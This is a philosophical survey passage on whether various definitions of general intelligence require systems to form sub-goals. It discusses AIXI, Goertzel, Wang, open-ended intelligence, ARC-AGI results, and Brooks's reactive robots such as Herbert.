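AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter devised, has the highest possible universal intelligence. This is partly by construction, since Legg and Hutter based their measure on an earlier ranking of agents in which AIXI provably comes top. But anyone who accepts the measure has to accept that AIXI is supremely intelligent, and it does not work by forming sub-goals. At each turn it chooses an action in four steps:

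1. It goes through every program that could be generating its environment and keeps those that would have produced exactly the observations and rewards it has received so far, given its own past actions.
2. It weights each of these programs according to length, halving the weight for every extra bit, so that it treats simpler explanations as more probable.
3. It works out the expected total reward of each available action, up to some horizon. To do this it considers every observation that might follow, every action it could take next, and so on, and assumes that it will always choose the best action later on.
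4. It takes the action with the highest expected total, waits for the next observation and reward, and starts again.

Suppose a robot that works this way faces a closed door. It has two moves, each of which can be to fetch a key or push the door, and it gets a reward of 1 if the door is open at the end. Suppose also that only two programs, both unrealistically short, fit its experience. According to a 3-bit program, the door is locked and opens only if the robot fetches the key and then pushes. According to a 5-bit program, the door is unlocked and any push opens it. The programs have weights of 1/8 and 1/32, which correspond to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the robot fetches the key first, it can open the door in either case, so its expected reward is 1. If it pushes first, its expected reward is only 0.2, so it fetches the key.

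The robot compares complete futures and performs the first move of the best one. It never adopts "hold the key" as a target and then looks for ways to reach it. An observer would naturally say that the robot wants the key in order to open the door, and would predict its behaviour correctly, but this sub-goal is only attributed to the robot.

The calculation assigns a value to the situation in which the robot is holding the key, and changing this value could change what the robot does. But AIXI assigns a value to every situation it might reach within its horizon, including those in which it has wasted both moves. If each of these values were a sub-goal, AIXI would have a sub-goal for every possible future. The values are more like the distances that a basic route-finder records for each junction.

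No physical system can run AIXI. Some programs never finish, and no general method can identify all of them, so AIXI could not complete even its first step. Hutter also described a computable version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs at most *l* bits long and runs each for at most *t* steps. Goertzel roughly describes it as searching all of these programs at every turn for the shortest one whose choice of next action would maximise expected reward. Even a limit of 300 bits, enough to store about 37 characters of ordinary text, allows about 4 × 10⁹⁰ programs, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

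AIXI*tl* is also a less clear example of intelligence without sub-goals than AIXI, because the program it selects might use sub-goals internally. AIXI refutes the claim that any possible system must have sub-goals to be generally intelligent, at least on Legg and Hutter's definition. A similar agent that used Goertzel's weights instead of program length would refute the claim for his pragmatic measure, but not for his efficient measure, which requires the agent to use a finite amount of computation.

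### Does efficiency favour sub-goals?

Dividing by the resources an agent uses partly, but not fully, restores the case for sub-goals, because breaking a task into parts often takes fewer resources than comparing every complete plan. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that three agents attempt the same task, that the task has a weight of 1, and that the amount of resources each attempt uses is certain.

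| Agent | Expected achievement | Cost | Efficient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive: compares all complete plans | 0.8 | 1,000 | 0.0008 |
| Task-splitting: forms sub-goals | 0.7 | 50 | 0.014 |
| Reflex: reacts immediately in a fixed way | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

The task-splitting agent scores 17.5 times as much as the exhaustive one, as we might hope. But the reflex agent outscores both, although it almost always fails. Using fewer resources raises an agent's score however the agent manages it, and an agent with no sub-goals can use fewer resources than one with good sub-goals.

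The problem gets worse with several tasks, because Goertzel divides achievement by resources used separately for each task before adding up the results. Suppose an easy task and a hard task each have a weight of 0.5. An agent that always succeeds at the easy task using 1 unit of resources, and never succeeds at the hard one, scores 0.5. If it learns to do the hard task as well as the task-splitting agent in the table, its score rises only to 0.507. It would gain more by using 2 per cent fewer resources on the easy task, which would raise its score to 0.51. Dividing total achievement by total resources would be no better. If the agent used 1 unit on the hard task when it was failing, learning to do that task would reduce its score from 0.5 to about 0.03.

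Goertzel could reasonably reply that his definition is about complex goals, and that a goal is not complex if a reflex agent has any real success at it. Given the resources each agent uses, the task-splitting agent scores higher once the reflex agent's achievement drops below 0.014, and a robot that can only shove at a locked door will achieve nothing. But the comparison then depends on the weights. Someone has to decide that tasks an agent can do by reacting, with few resources, should count for little, and Goertzel and Monroe's worry about who defines complexity applies to that decision too.

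The formula also counts only the resources that the agent uses while pursuing the goal. If evolution or a programmer spent enormous effort working out the right reactions beforehand, the agent benefits from that effort, but the formula doesn't count it. The formula does count memory, which would rule out an astronomically large table of responses, but a compact set of well-chosen reactions could score very well.

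#### Breadth

Goertzel separately measures intellectual breadth, which is how widely an agent's abilities are spread across contexts. A context is a combination of environment, goal and time period. For each context, he divides the agent's achievement by the computational resources it uses, then multiplies the result by the context's weight. He rescales these figures to add up to 1. Breadth is the entropy of the resulting shares, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of each context. It is 0 if all of the agent's success comes from one context, and highest if success is spread evenly.

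Suppose there are four equally weighted tasks, and the three agents perform on each as they did in the table above. A fourth agent, with a narrower reflex, scores 0.05 on one task and zero on the others.

| Agent | Average efficient score | Breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | 0.0008 | 2 bits |
| Task-splitting | 0.014 | 2 bits |
| Broad reflex | 0.05 | 2 bits |
| Narrow reflex | 0.0125 | 0 bits |

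In 2010, Goertzel proposed breadth as a rigorous way to tell general AI from narrow AI, and it correctly classifies the narrow reflex agent as a specialist. But it doesn't separate the broad reflex agent from the task-splitting one, because it measures how evenly an agent's success is spread across tasks, not how much the agent succeeds. An agent can even lose breadth by improving. If the task-splitting agent became ten times as efficient at one of the four tasks and stayed the same at the rest, its breadth would fall from 2 bits to about 1.15.

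#### A Pareto comparison

Goertzel also suggests treating time, memory and energy as quantities to minimise alongside the goals to achieve, without combining everything into one score. In a Pareto comparison, one agent beats another only if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. None of the three original agents beats another on this test, because those that achieve more also use more resources.

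This is an improvement because the reflex agent no longer wins, but neither does the task-splitting agent. To choose between the agents, we have to add a budget or a minimum standard. With a budget of 10 units, only the reflex agent can operate. With 100 units the task-splitting agent is best, and with 1,000 units the exhaustive agent is. In this example, sub-goals are worth having when resources are limited but not extremely scarce.

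Even then, the agent's advantage comes from how much it achieves with the computation it uses. An agent that achieved 0.7 using 40 units of computation, without forming any sub-goals, would score higher. On any of Goertzel's measures, sub-goals matter only if they are the best way to get good results with little computation, which is a fact about computation that the measures don't determine.

### Sub-goals in CogPrime and Hyperon

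Goertzel's designs use sub-goals. CogPrime is a plan for a complete AI system, and developers have built parts of it in OpenCog, an open-source framework. Hyperon is a later, largely rewritten version of OpenCog.

CogPrime's goal-directed behaviour relies on rules of the form

Context ∧ Procedure → Goal.

Such a rule means that if the system carries out a certain procedure in a certain context, it will achieve a certain goal with some estimated probability. A rule may have gaps, and much of the system's thinking consists of filling them. Goertzel illustrates this with a virtual dog. If the dog wants to please its owner, who is saying "fetch" near a ball, it has the context and the goal but must learn a procedure. If it wants food and knows that begging has worked before, it has the goal and the procedure but must find a suitable context, probably one with a friendly person in it.

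The dog can also derive a new goal. Suppose it wants food and notices that other dogs are often heading to food. It can use Probabilistic Logic Networks, CogPrime's system for reasoning under uncertainty, to infer that following them will help it find food. "Follow other dogs" then becomes the goal in new rules, and the dog can look for contexts and procedures that achieve it. This is goal derivation in much the same sense as in NARS. The result is clearly a represented sub-goal, because the system stores it and searches for ways to achieve it.

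These examples illustrate the design and are not experimental results. Developers did use a variant of OpenCog to control virtual dogs in 2007 and 2008. Goertzel reports that the dogs learned behaviours by imitation and reinforcement, responded to simple language and explored their surroundings, but he doesn't list deriving sub-goals among their abilities. A later project, still under way when he wrote, would have been a better test. An agent in a game world was to watch a character build steps to reach a high object. If it later wanted such an object and had no materials for steps, it was supposed to realise that it needed another way to get up there, such as asking someone tall for help. An agent that managed this would have the sub-goal of getting high enough, and not just a habit of building steps.

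In his 2021 review, Goertzel describes practical AI systems as nested decision systems. At each stage, a decision system chooses an action available in its current state, receives an immediate reward or penalty, and moves to a new state. The outermost system pursues the top goals, such as surviving or discovering new things. To choose its actions, it relies on inner systems, each of which searches for inputs that maximize some function. Goertzel calls the aims of these inner systems "function-optimization subgoals".

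An example in his CogPrime overview shows how this could work. Someone asks an agent to build a block structure that will surprise a person called Bob. The agent imagines ways to build one and estimates how much each would surprise Bob. The outer goal is to surprise Bob, and the inner sub-goal is to find a building procedure with a high estimate. In the 2021 framework, the inner system's state is the set of procedures it has evaluated so far. Its actions are to combine promising procedures into new ones and evaluate those, and its reward is what it learns about which procedures have high estimates.

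This kind of sub-goal is about something the agent needs to work out, like the novice's aim of finding out whether an appliance is plugged in, rather than something it needs to do in the world, like the virtual dog's aim of following other dogs. The developers fix part of it in advance by deciding which kinds of inner system there are, but the current task determines which function each system has to maximise. By Wang's standard, this kind of sub-goal therefore falls somewhere between a built-in subroutine and a newly derived goal.

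Nested sub-goals are Goertzel's preferred way of making his framework practical, but the framework does not require them. It also covers greedy algorithms, which favour whatever has the best immediate reward, and AIXI*tl*. He also mentions training a model to suggest a whole series of actions from an overall view of the situation.

Hyperon leaves developers even more freedom. Goertzel and colleagues intend it for strongly goal-driven systems, for self-organising networks with no built-in notion of a goal, and for anything in between. Programmers can supply the top-level goals, or the system can form them itself. The paper describes deriving sub-goals from top-level goals as "relatively straightforward", using concept formation and probabilistic reasoning, but gives no details of how well this works.

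### Explicit and implicit goals

A system that has no built-in notion of a goal could still fit Goertzel's definition, because he recognises implicit goals as well as explicit ones. In a talk about an earlier AI system, Novamente, Goertzel (2007) described a system's explicit goals as what it thinks it is doing and its implicit goals as what it acts as though it is doing. He gave a personal example in *Goals and Meta-Goals* (2010), an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. When he ran a company in the late 1990s, his explicit goals were to make money and to build advanced AI, weighted about equally. Looking back, he thought he had acted as though the weights were about 70 per cent AI and 30 per cent money.

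An implicit goal can become explicit if a system detects a pattern in its own behaviour and stores it as a goal. In the 2007 talk, Goertzel compared this to how Novamente formed concepts. If Novamente detected that it often used its entries for "cat", "mouse", "tail" and "furry" together, it could group them under a new entry and use that entry in reasoning.

Goertzel's distinction between explicit and implicit goals roughly matches the one between represented and attributed goals. A represented goal has to guide behaviour, but an explicit goal may influence behaviour less than the system supposes, as Goertzel's own aim of making money did. An implicit goal may exist only in an observer's description, or it may depend on something real but diffuse inside the system. CogPrime stores some of its knowledge in patterns of activity spread across many entries in its memory. If such a pattern steered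 the system towards food, and disrupting it changed where the system went, the pattern could count as a represented goal even though no single entry encoded "find food".

This matters for the definition because Goertzel doesn't require the goals that a system achieves to be explicit. In the 2012 overview, he says that goal-oriented behaviour basically amounts to interacting with the environment in a way that "appears like an attempt to maximize some reasonably simple function". An observer can apply that test without looking inside the system. A system could therefore achieve complex goals, in his sense, without representing even its original goals, let alone any sub-goals. (He has since become less attached to the definition itself, and now doubts that achieving goals is the core of intelligence.)

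### Where Goertzel and Wang disagree

Goertzel presents sub-goals as part of a good design for a machine that people could actually build, rather than as a condition of intelligence. He says that CogPrime is one path to general intelligence among several, and that representing goals explicitly is "one effective way" to handle them. He does think that general intelligence relies heavily on cognitive synergy when resources are limited, meaning that different learning processes help one another when one gets stuck. A system might form sub-goals as part of this, but cooperation between learning processes doesn't obviously require them.

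Goertzel argues that achieving goals in an environment requires adapting to it, and vice versa, so his definition and those based on adaptation largely describe the same thing. But the reflex agent, which gets the best efficient score in the example, never learns anything, so Wang would call it instinctive and deny it any intelligence. The definitions agree only if most of the weight goes to environments in which no fixed set of reactions would do well.

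Goertzel and Wang also treat resources differently. In 2012 Goertzel defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments "using limited resources". Wang also requires limited resources, but he adds that they must be insufficient for the problem, whereas a system that ran a perfect procedure and used few resources would score highly on Goertzel's measure of efficient intelligence.

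Suppose someone proved that no system with insufficient knowledge and resources could handle complex and unfamiliar tasks without deriving sub-goals. That would establish most of what Wang wants to show, although he would still have to account for systems that attempt such tasks and fail, since his definition counts them as intelligent too. For Goertzel, the proof would show only that machines with insufficient knowledge and resources need sub-goals, because AIXI would still be a supremely intelligent agent without any.

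## Definitions of intelligence without a fixed goal

Wang and Goertzel both begin with a system that already has goals. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, argued that this leaves out the most general part of intelligence, which is the process that gives a system its goals. A sub-goal has to serve some other goal, so if intelligence is at work before a system has any goals, it is at work before the system could have sub-goals.

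### Open-ended intelligence

Weinbaum and Veitas object to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, and they think Goertzel's has the same fault. Both definitions assume an agent that already has a clear boundary with its environment, some general abilities, and a goal that makes some situations better than others. Real agents don't appear ready-made, so some earlier process must have produced them, and the definitions leave out any intelligence in that process.

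In their view, general intelligence starts with forming problems, well before solving them, so an agent that can only pursue the goals it is given is not fully general. Giving the agent a universal goal that combined every possible goal would not help, because actions that served some goals would work against others, as when one goal is to melt ice and another is to keep it frozen. The agent needs a particular goal before it can act intelligently, and settling on one may be a gradual process that itself takes intelligence.

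Legg and Hutter could reply that a measure of ability doesn't have to explain where the ability came from. We can time a sprinter without knowing how she trained. Weinbaum and Veitas partly accept this, since they offer their concept as a complement to the usual one. But they go too far in claiming that the usual definition excludes environments containing other intelligent agents whose goals emerge as they interact. Legg and Hutter's environment can be any program a computer could run, including one that simulates agents who learn and change their minds. However, a fixed rule in the environment still determines the tested agent's rewards, so the agent earns no credit for forming a goal of its own.

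Their alternative relies on individuation, a term they take from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon for the process by which a distinct individual comes into being. An agent and its goals form together, roughly as follows:

1. Many separate parts affect one another, and by chance some affect each other more than they affect the rest.
2. Parts that are already in step tend to interact more often, so the cluster stands out from its surroundings. This creates a boundary between an agent and an environment.
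3. Processes inside the cluster come to sustain one another, and the cluster begins to resist change.
4. The cluster keeps certain quantities within a range, as a body does with its temperature. Weinbaum and Veitas call these quantities values, and describe values as "consolidated goals".

One of their examples is haggling in a market. Several vendors sell the same goods at different prices, and the prices converge as buyers and sellers exchange information, although nobody was aiming for the resulting price. To extend the example, suppose the onion sellers get used to a price of £1 a kilo, start to defend it, and eventually form a guild that fines anyone who charges less. The guild is a new agent with a boundary, since some sellers belong to it and others don't, and its goal is to keep the price at £1. For each seller, a stable price may well be a sub-goal that serves earning a living, but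 for the guild it is an original goal, because the guild had no earlier goal to derive it from.

Weinbaum and Veitas think natural evolution deserves to be called a general intelligence more than anything else, because it produced organisms that solve problems nobody had posed. Evolution doesn't represent any goals, so by their standard a general intelligence without sub-goals already exists.

This could equally be a reason to doubt the standard. Wang judges definitions by Carnap's criteria, which include similarity to ordinary usage and exactness, and open-ended intelligence does poorly on both. Weinbaum and Veitas attribute a limited intelligence even to rivers and stars. They suggest measuring open-ended intelligence by combining how strongly a system's parts depend on one another with its operational complexity, which is meant to capture how many distinct behaviours the whole system can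 show. They don't specify how to combine the two. They write that completely independent parts have the highest operational complexity, but their simplified formula gives such parts a score of zero, because it averages the mutual information between groups of parts and independent parts have none. They acknowledge that measurement is an unsolved problem, and for now we cannot test whether a system has open-ended intelligence, let alone whether it needs sub-goals to have it.

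### Goertzel's later view

Goertzel sympathized with this criticism, although it applied to his own definition. In 2017, he and Monroe wrote that, on the open-ended view, the core of intelligence is changing oneself to understand the world in new ways and acquire new goals, rather than succeeding at goals one already knows. They also suggested that focusing on solving problems and achieving goals captures only part of what is interesting about people, dolphins and crows.

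In his 2021 review, Goertzel describes intelligence as open-ended and denies that any single number or list of numbers can capture it. He treats skill at achieving goals as one measurable aspect of intelligence, alongside joy, growth and choice. He defines joy, for example, as the persistence of patterns over time, and growth as the creation of new ones. A system could therefore grow, in this sense, without achieving any goal.

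Goertzel concludes that we should neither understand nor build real-world general intelligences as simple maximisers of a single utility function, a rule that scores every outcome on one scale. He would have early general AI systems pursue several objectives at once, including versions of joy, growth and choice as well as survival and human safety. A designer could still combine these into a single utility function by giving each a fixed weight and adding them up. More importantly, Goertzel expects an advanced system to reinterpret its goals in new situations and revise them as it improves its own code, in which case no function written in advance would describe everything it comes to pursue.

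His practical designs, including those in the same review, still use sub-goals. But if achieving goals is only one aspect of intelligence, a system that was bad at forming sub-goals would be weak in that aspect and might still be strong in others.

### New goals that are not sub-goals

Suppose a child accidentally hits a saucepan with a spoon, enjoys the sound, and comes to want to keep a beat. If she then looks for a second spoon to drum with both hands, getting the spoon is a sub-goal. Keeping a beat is a new original goal, because she didn't adopt it expecting it to help her achieve something else.

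The child enjoyed the sound of drumming first, and the enjoyment changed what she wanted without any belief about means and ends. If she had taken up drumming because she believed it would be fun, it would be right to say that she had wanted to enjoy herself all along and that drumming was a means to enjoyment.

An observer can nearly always find some broad goal, such as survival or growth, and treat everything a system later wants as a means to it. The enactive approach to cognition, on which Weinbaum and Veitas draw, comes close to this by treating all of an organism's values as aspects of preserving its own identity. Weinbaum and Veitas disagree, because they think values can begin to form before there is a stable identity to preserve. But even if the enactive approach is right, an organism need not derive its goals from the goal of preserving itself. An animal can want sugar without believing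 that sugar will keep it alive, because evolution favoured ancestors that wanted it.

A system that acquired all its goals the way the child acquired drumming would generate goals but not sub-goals, and it could still satisfy an open-ended definition. But it would have trouble with a complex goal. If the child comes to want to play in a band, she has to find drums, other players and somewhere to rehearse. Wang's argument from limited resources applies to this goal just as it would to one someone else had given her.

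### Constructing goals and means together

In both NARS and CogPrime, a system starts with a goal and then looks for a means, which becomes a sub-goal. Prudkov (2025), in *On the construction of artificial general intelligence*, argues that people don't work in this order. He regards intelligence as how efficiently an agent achieves goals. He classifies agents by whether their goals and means are innate or arbitrary, and by whether the two are constructed jointly or separately.

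In this classification, animals have basic goals and means that are innate and fit each other from birth. Prudkov puts neural networks that optimise a fixed criterion in the same category. Traditional symbolic AI programs can take on arbitrary goals but have to search separately for the means, and the number of possibilities quickly becomes unmanageable. Ten options at each of ten steps give ten billion possible sequences. An agent whose innate goals and innate means had separate origins would not work, because they generally wouldn't fit each other and the agent couldn't change them. The remaining category is agents that construct arbitrary goals together with the means to achieve them, and Prudkov thinks people belong to it. He suggests that the mind unconsciously settles on whichever combination of goal and means takes the least effort to construct. This avoids a long search, but the result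 may be wrong if a mistaken combination is the easiest to construct.

Prudkov gives the example of a hungry person who thinks of a few grocery shops. The shops come to mind along with their routes, their prices and how she feels about them, so she never has the goal of getting food without also having some means in mind. She may then compare the shops deliberately, but he treats this as a secondary process within a picture of the situation that she has already formed.

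Prudkov makes a more radical claim about someone who has to reach the 35th floor of a skyscraper. The person could take the lift, climb the stairs if the power is off, or scale the outside wall if the stairs have collapsed. Prudkov thinks these only appear to be three means to one goal, because each method requires a different state of mind with its own goals and means.

But something has to stay the same to explain why a person who finds the lift out of order tries the stairs instead of going home. In Prudkov's own account, goals form a hierarchy whose lower levels can change while the upper ones stay the same. Climbing the stairs can then be a sub-goal of reaching the 35th floor, even if the person never had that goal without also having some method in mind. A sub-goal has to depend on its parent goal, but it doesn't have to form after it. If Prudkov is right, this is a bigger problem for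 goal derivation than for sub-goals, because derivation starts from a goal that the system already has.

His evidence is mixed. He cites research suggesting that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for goal-directed behaviour, does not process goals and means separately. He also considers the objection that people often have goals without knowing how to achieve them, such as his own wish to be a winged dragon roaming between the stars. He answers that even this wish involves selecting some aspect of reality, and that the mind picks an unsuitable means when it has no suitable one. This makes the theory very hard to refute, because any apparent absence of means counts as an unsuitable means.

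Prudkov also built a simulated organism that moves around a field of 200 coloured objects. It tends to get stuck because several objects pull it in different directions. With ordinary learning and a fixed network, it touched an average of about 10 objects in 15 minutes. When it could also add new "goal neurons" to its network, it touched about 61. When Prudkov moved this version away from a place where it had been stuck for a long time, it sometimes went straight back, which he interprets as pursuing a goal. The simulation shows that changing the network's structure can help the organism get unstuck, but the organism has only one level of goals, so the simulation can't show how goals and sub-goals relate.

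### Acquiring new skills

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system acquires skills, taking into account what it already knew, how much experience it needed, and how far the tasks differed from that experience. As on Wang's account, a chess program can be highly skilled but have little intelligence, here because it needed millions of practice games. The tasks supply the goals, and the definition doesn't mention sub-goals.

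In the first two versions of the test, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a system is given a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that a system can solve these tasks by exploiting the way they are presented, without exploring anything. Such a system may not need explicit sub-goals either. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a small network that solved about 76 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks by predicting the answer grid. The design has no separate step for setting intermediate targets, although the network might have learned to represent some. The network is also a poor example of intelligence by Chollet's standard, because its developers trained it specifically on ARC data.

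The third version comes much closer to testing whether a system sets goals. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes small games played on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules, including what counts as winning. The foundation lists goal-setting as one of four abilities the games test, along with exploration, modelling, and planning and execution. It defines goal-setting as identifying "interesting or desirable future states without explicit instructions".

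But the games don't require a system to invent a goal, because the standard prompt gives an AI model the goal of winning. Suppose the model infers that it wins by moving a block onto a marked square. It has then derived a goal in Wang's sense, by combining the goal of winning with a belief about how to win. One could also say that it has merely found out what its original goal was. The model more clearly has a sub-goal if it then decides to clear a path for the block.

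AI models now do extremely well on all three versions. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best score on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks in the foundation's annual competition rose from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the leading models all scored below 1 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September the model had scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent when its reasoning was preserved between requests. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100 per cent with its reasoning preserved.

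These scores don't show whether the models formed sub-goals, because the test counts only completed levels and the number of actions. For each completed level, it divides a human benchmark by the number of actions the system took and squares the result, with a cap for systems that do much better than people. A system that takes twice as many actions as the benchmark scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. This penalises blind trial and error in the game, but not in the system's internal calculations, which don't count as actions. Once a system had learned the rules, it could compare every complete sequence of moves internally, as AIXI would, without losing points.

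The foundation released a program that gets full marks on the public games by replaying recorded human moves, without deriving anything. Replaying moves would be useless on the private games, which the foundation uses for official scores, but the program shows that a perfect score alone is weak evidence of how a system works.

There is some indirect evidence about how the models play. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote down a game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning its moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes an earlier model's improvement to keeping its past reasoning and condensing long histories. Models evidently benefit from remembering what they have worked out, which could include sub-goals but could also be mostly the rules of the game. Researchers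 could test this by changing an intermediate target in a model's notes, but not the rules, and seeing whether the model pursued the new target.

### Matching human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues give another ability-based definition, describing artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, an influential classification of human mental abilities. They test ten broad abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, memory and on-the-spot reasoning, and weight them equally.

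The definition includes planning under on-the-spot reasoning, so a system that couldn't plan would fall short of the standard. This is the closest the definition comes to requiring sub-goals. But a system could produce a good plan by adapting one it remembers or by comparing complete sequences of actions. A test that scores only the plan also can't show whether its steps go on to guide the system's actions, as represented sub-goals would. The definition also takes its list of abilities from people, so even if every system that passed formed sub-goals, this might reflect the choice of a human standard rather than a requirement of intelligence in general.

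### The definitions compared

The table shows whether each definition requires a system to derive and represent its own sub-goals, under each of the four readings of "necessary". "Open" means the answer depends on something the definition does not settle, usually a fact about computation or engineering.

| Definition | What it says about goals | Part of the definition? | Any possible system? | Any limited system? | Machines in practice? |
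|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakshi: acquiring competencies in any domain | Nothing specific | No | Probably not | Open | Open |
| Wang: adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources | The system has goals | No | No: a microbe that learns | Only, perhaps, at higher levels of intelligence | Open at higher levels |
| Thórisson: adaptation under constraints | The agent can invent its own constraints | Almost | Yes, unless implicit sub-goals are enough | Same | Same |
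| Crosby and Shevlin: Wang's definition plus complex tasks | Tasks must be complex | No | No, if a Resilient Expert counts | Same | Open |
| Xu: adaptation to an open environment | Motivation is a disputed principle | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in many environments | Rewards specify the goal | No | No: AIXI | Open | Open |
| Goertzel, original: achieving complex goals | Someone supplies the goals | No | No, unless efficiency counts | Open | Open |
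| Weinbaum and Veitas: open-ended intelligence | Goals form along with the agent | No | No: evolution | No: evolution | Open |
| Goertzel, later: several aspects of intelligence | Achieving goals is one aspect | No | No | Open | Open |
| Prudkov: efficiency in achieving goals | People construct goals and means together | No | No | No, if he is right | Open |
| Chollet: efficiency in acquiring skills | Tasks supply the goals | No | No | Open | Open |
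| Hendrycks and colleagues: matching an educated adult | Tests supply the goals, and planning is one skill | No | No | Open | Open |

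## The case that intelligent behaviour needs no sub-goals

Most of these definitions leave open whether a system with limited resources needs sub-goals. In the 1980s, several researchers at MIT argued that organised behaviour does not have to come from plans, and built machines to support their case. Other sceptics point to animals, whose behaviour often serves ends they know nothing about. Still others think of general intelligence as a capacity that a system could have without pursuing anything.

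### Robots that react

A typical mobile robot of the early 1980s built a model of its surroundings from sensor readings, planned a course of action within the model, and then carried out the plan. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1985), the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks instead divided the control system into layers, each of which connects sensors to motors and produces a complete behaviour. The lowest layer makes the robot avoid objects. Those above it make the robot wander, explore, build maps, monitor changes, identify objects, plan changes to the world and reason about how objects behave. The layers run at the same time, and a higher one can override a lower one. A robot with only the bottom two layers will wander around a room without hitting anything, and its builders can add exploration later without redesigning the rest.

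Brooks's student Jonathan Connell used this approach to build Herbert, a robot that collected drinks cans from offices at MIT. *A colony architecture for an artificial creature* (Connell, 1989) describes the design, in which separate behaviours control the wheels, arm and hand and hardly communicate with one another.

| What triggers the behaviour | What Herbert does | Sub-goal an observer might attribute |
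|---|---|---|
| An obstacle is close | Steers away | Avoid a collision |
| The scanner picks up something shaped like a table | Drives towards it | Reach a table |
| The scanner picks up something shaped like a can | Turns to face it and stops | Line up with the can |
| The wheels are not turning | Reaches out with the arm | Get the hand to the can |
| Something breaks an infrared beam between the fingers | Closes the hand | Grasp the can |
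| The hand is holding something | Pulls in the arm and heads home | Deliver the can |

No part of Herbert stores this sequence. The steps happen in the right order because each one tends to put the robot in a situation that triggers the next. People often leave cans on tables, so the scanner is more likely to detect a can once Herbert has driven up to a table. When Herbert stops in front of the can, its arm starts moving simply because its wheels have stopped.

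If someone puts a can between Herbert's fingers while the robot is still looking for a table, its hand closes and it goes home. We would expect the same of a robot whose goal of reaching a table was only a means to getting a can. The shopper in the earlier example likewise drops her trip to the shop when a neighbour brings her vegetables. So dropping a means once it becomes unnecessary is weaker evidence of a represented sub-goal than it first appears. Herbert differs from a person when something goes wrong. If the building had no tables, a person would think about where else people leave cans, while Herbert would go on wandering.

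Herbert is a good counterexample to Wang's inference from steps to goals. It is better than the microbe that learns when to turn, because Herbert's steps depend on one another (it can't grasp a can before it has found one). But Herbert never combines steps in new ways. It doesn't learn, so Wang would call it instinctive, and it would score close to zero on Legg and Hutter's measure because it can do only one thing. Herbert refutes the claim that orderly behaviour in several steps requires represented sub-goals, but that claim is not one of the four readings of "necessary".

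Other robots of this kind did useful but similarly narrow things. Brooks's group built six-legged robots that walked over rough ground and a robot that gave crude tours of the laboratory. The approach also helped teams at Martin Marietta and Carnegie Mellon, which were developing a self-driving vehicle for the US Defense Department's research agency in the 1980s. The first attempts built a three-dimensional model of the road and planned a path along it, and they failed. Both teams succeeded by picking out the road in the camera image and continually steering to stay on it. However, a reactive system is well suited to staying on a road but may not be suited to choosing which road to take.

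Brooks's original design doesn't rule out sub-goals either. Its top two layers were for planning and reasoning, and even the exploring layer was meant to pick a distant place that looked reachable and head there. He later argued that planning and reasoning could emerge from simpler layers working together, but he also wrote that researchers could not yet tell what intelligence requires. He thought that for now they could only show that a particular approach was enough to produce interesting behaviour.

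### Agre on everyday activity

Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, made a similar argument about people. He thought that everyday life is mostly routine, that the world is mostly benign, and that people get by through improvisation. In his view, a plan is only one of the things people consult when deciding what to do now. He was arguing against the view that people act by carrying out plans much as a computer runs a program, which he traced to a 1960 book by the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram.

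He called his alternative a running argument. At every moment, the agent weighs the reasons for and against its options and decides again what to do. It has to update only the reasons that have changed, which are usually few because one moment is much like the last. It also records the reasons behind each new conclusion, so it can reuse the conclusion if the same reasons come up again. Suppose a cook is about to chop some parsley when the pan starts to smoke. A cook who is constantly deciding what to do would turn down the heat, while one who was running a program would chop the parsley first unless the program had a special instruction about smoke.

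This argument counts strongly against treating plans as programs, but hardly at all against sub-goals. Agre does not deny that people have goals, since he writes that "rational, goal-directed activity need not be organized by a plan". If the cook needs onions and believes they are in the cupboard, she can conclude that she should go to the cupboard, and reach the same conclusion again a second later. She has then derived the same sub-goal twice without having a plan.

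The argument suggests that people derive sub-goals less often than the 1960 book implies. Someone making tea in her own kitchen may just react to seeing an empty kettle. But she can do this partly because somebody once worked out where to keep the kettle, and partly because she has made tea before. Agre's system, like NARS with its learned skills, has to do a new piece of reasoning once before it can reuse the result. Wang and most others who define general intelligence are more interested in unfamiliar tasks than in familiar ones.

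### Can reactions cover enough situations?

A purely reactive system needs a suitable response to every situation it might meet. In the late 1980s, Marcel Schoppers proposed "universal plans", which specify what to do in each possible situation, so that a system can look at its surroundings and act without working out a sequence of steps. Ginsberg (1989) objected in *Universal Planning* that the table of responses would generally grow exponentially with the complexity of the domain. Each added fact that can be true or false doubles the number of possible situations, so the table soon becomes impossibly large, like the one that lists an action for every possible history. Ginsberg concluded that a system needs to do some reasoning when it acts.

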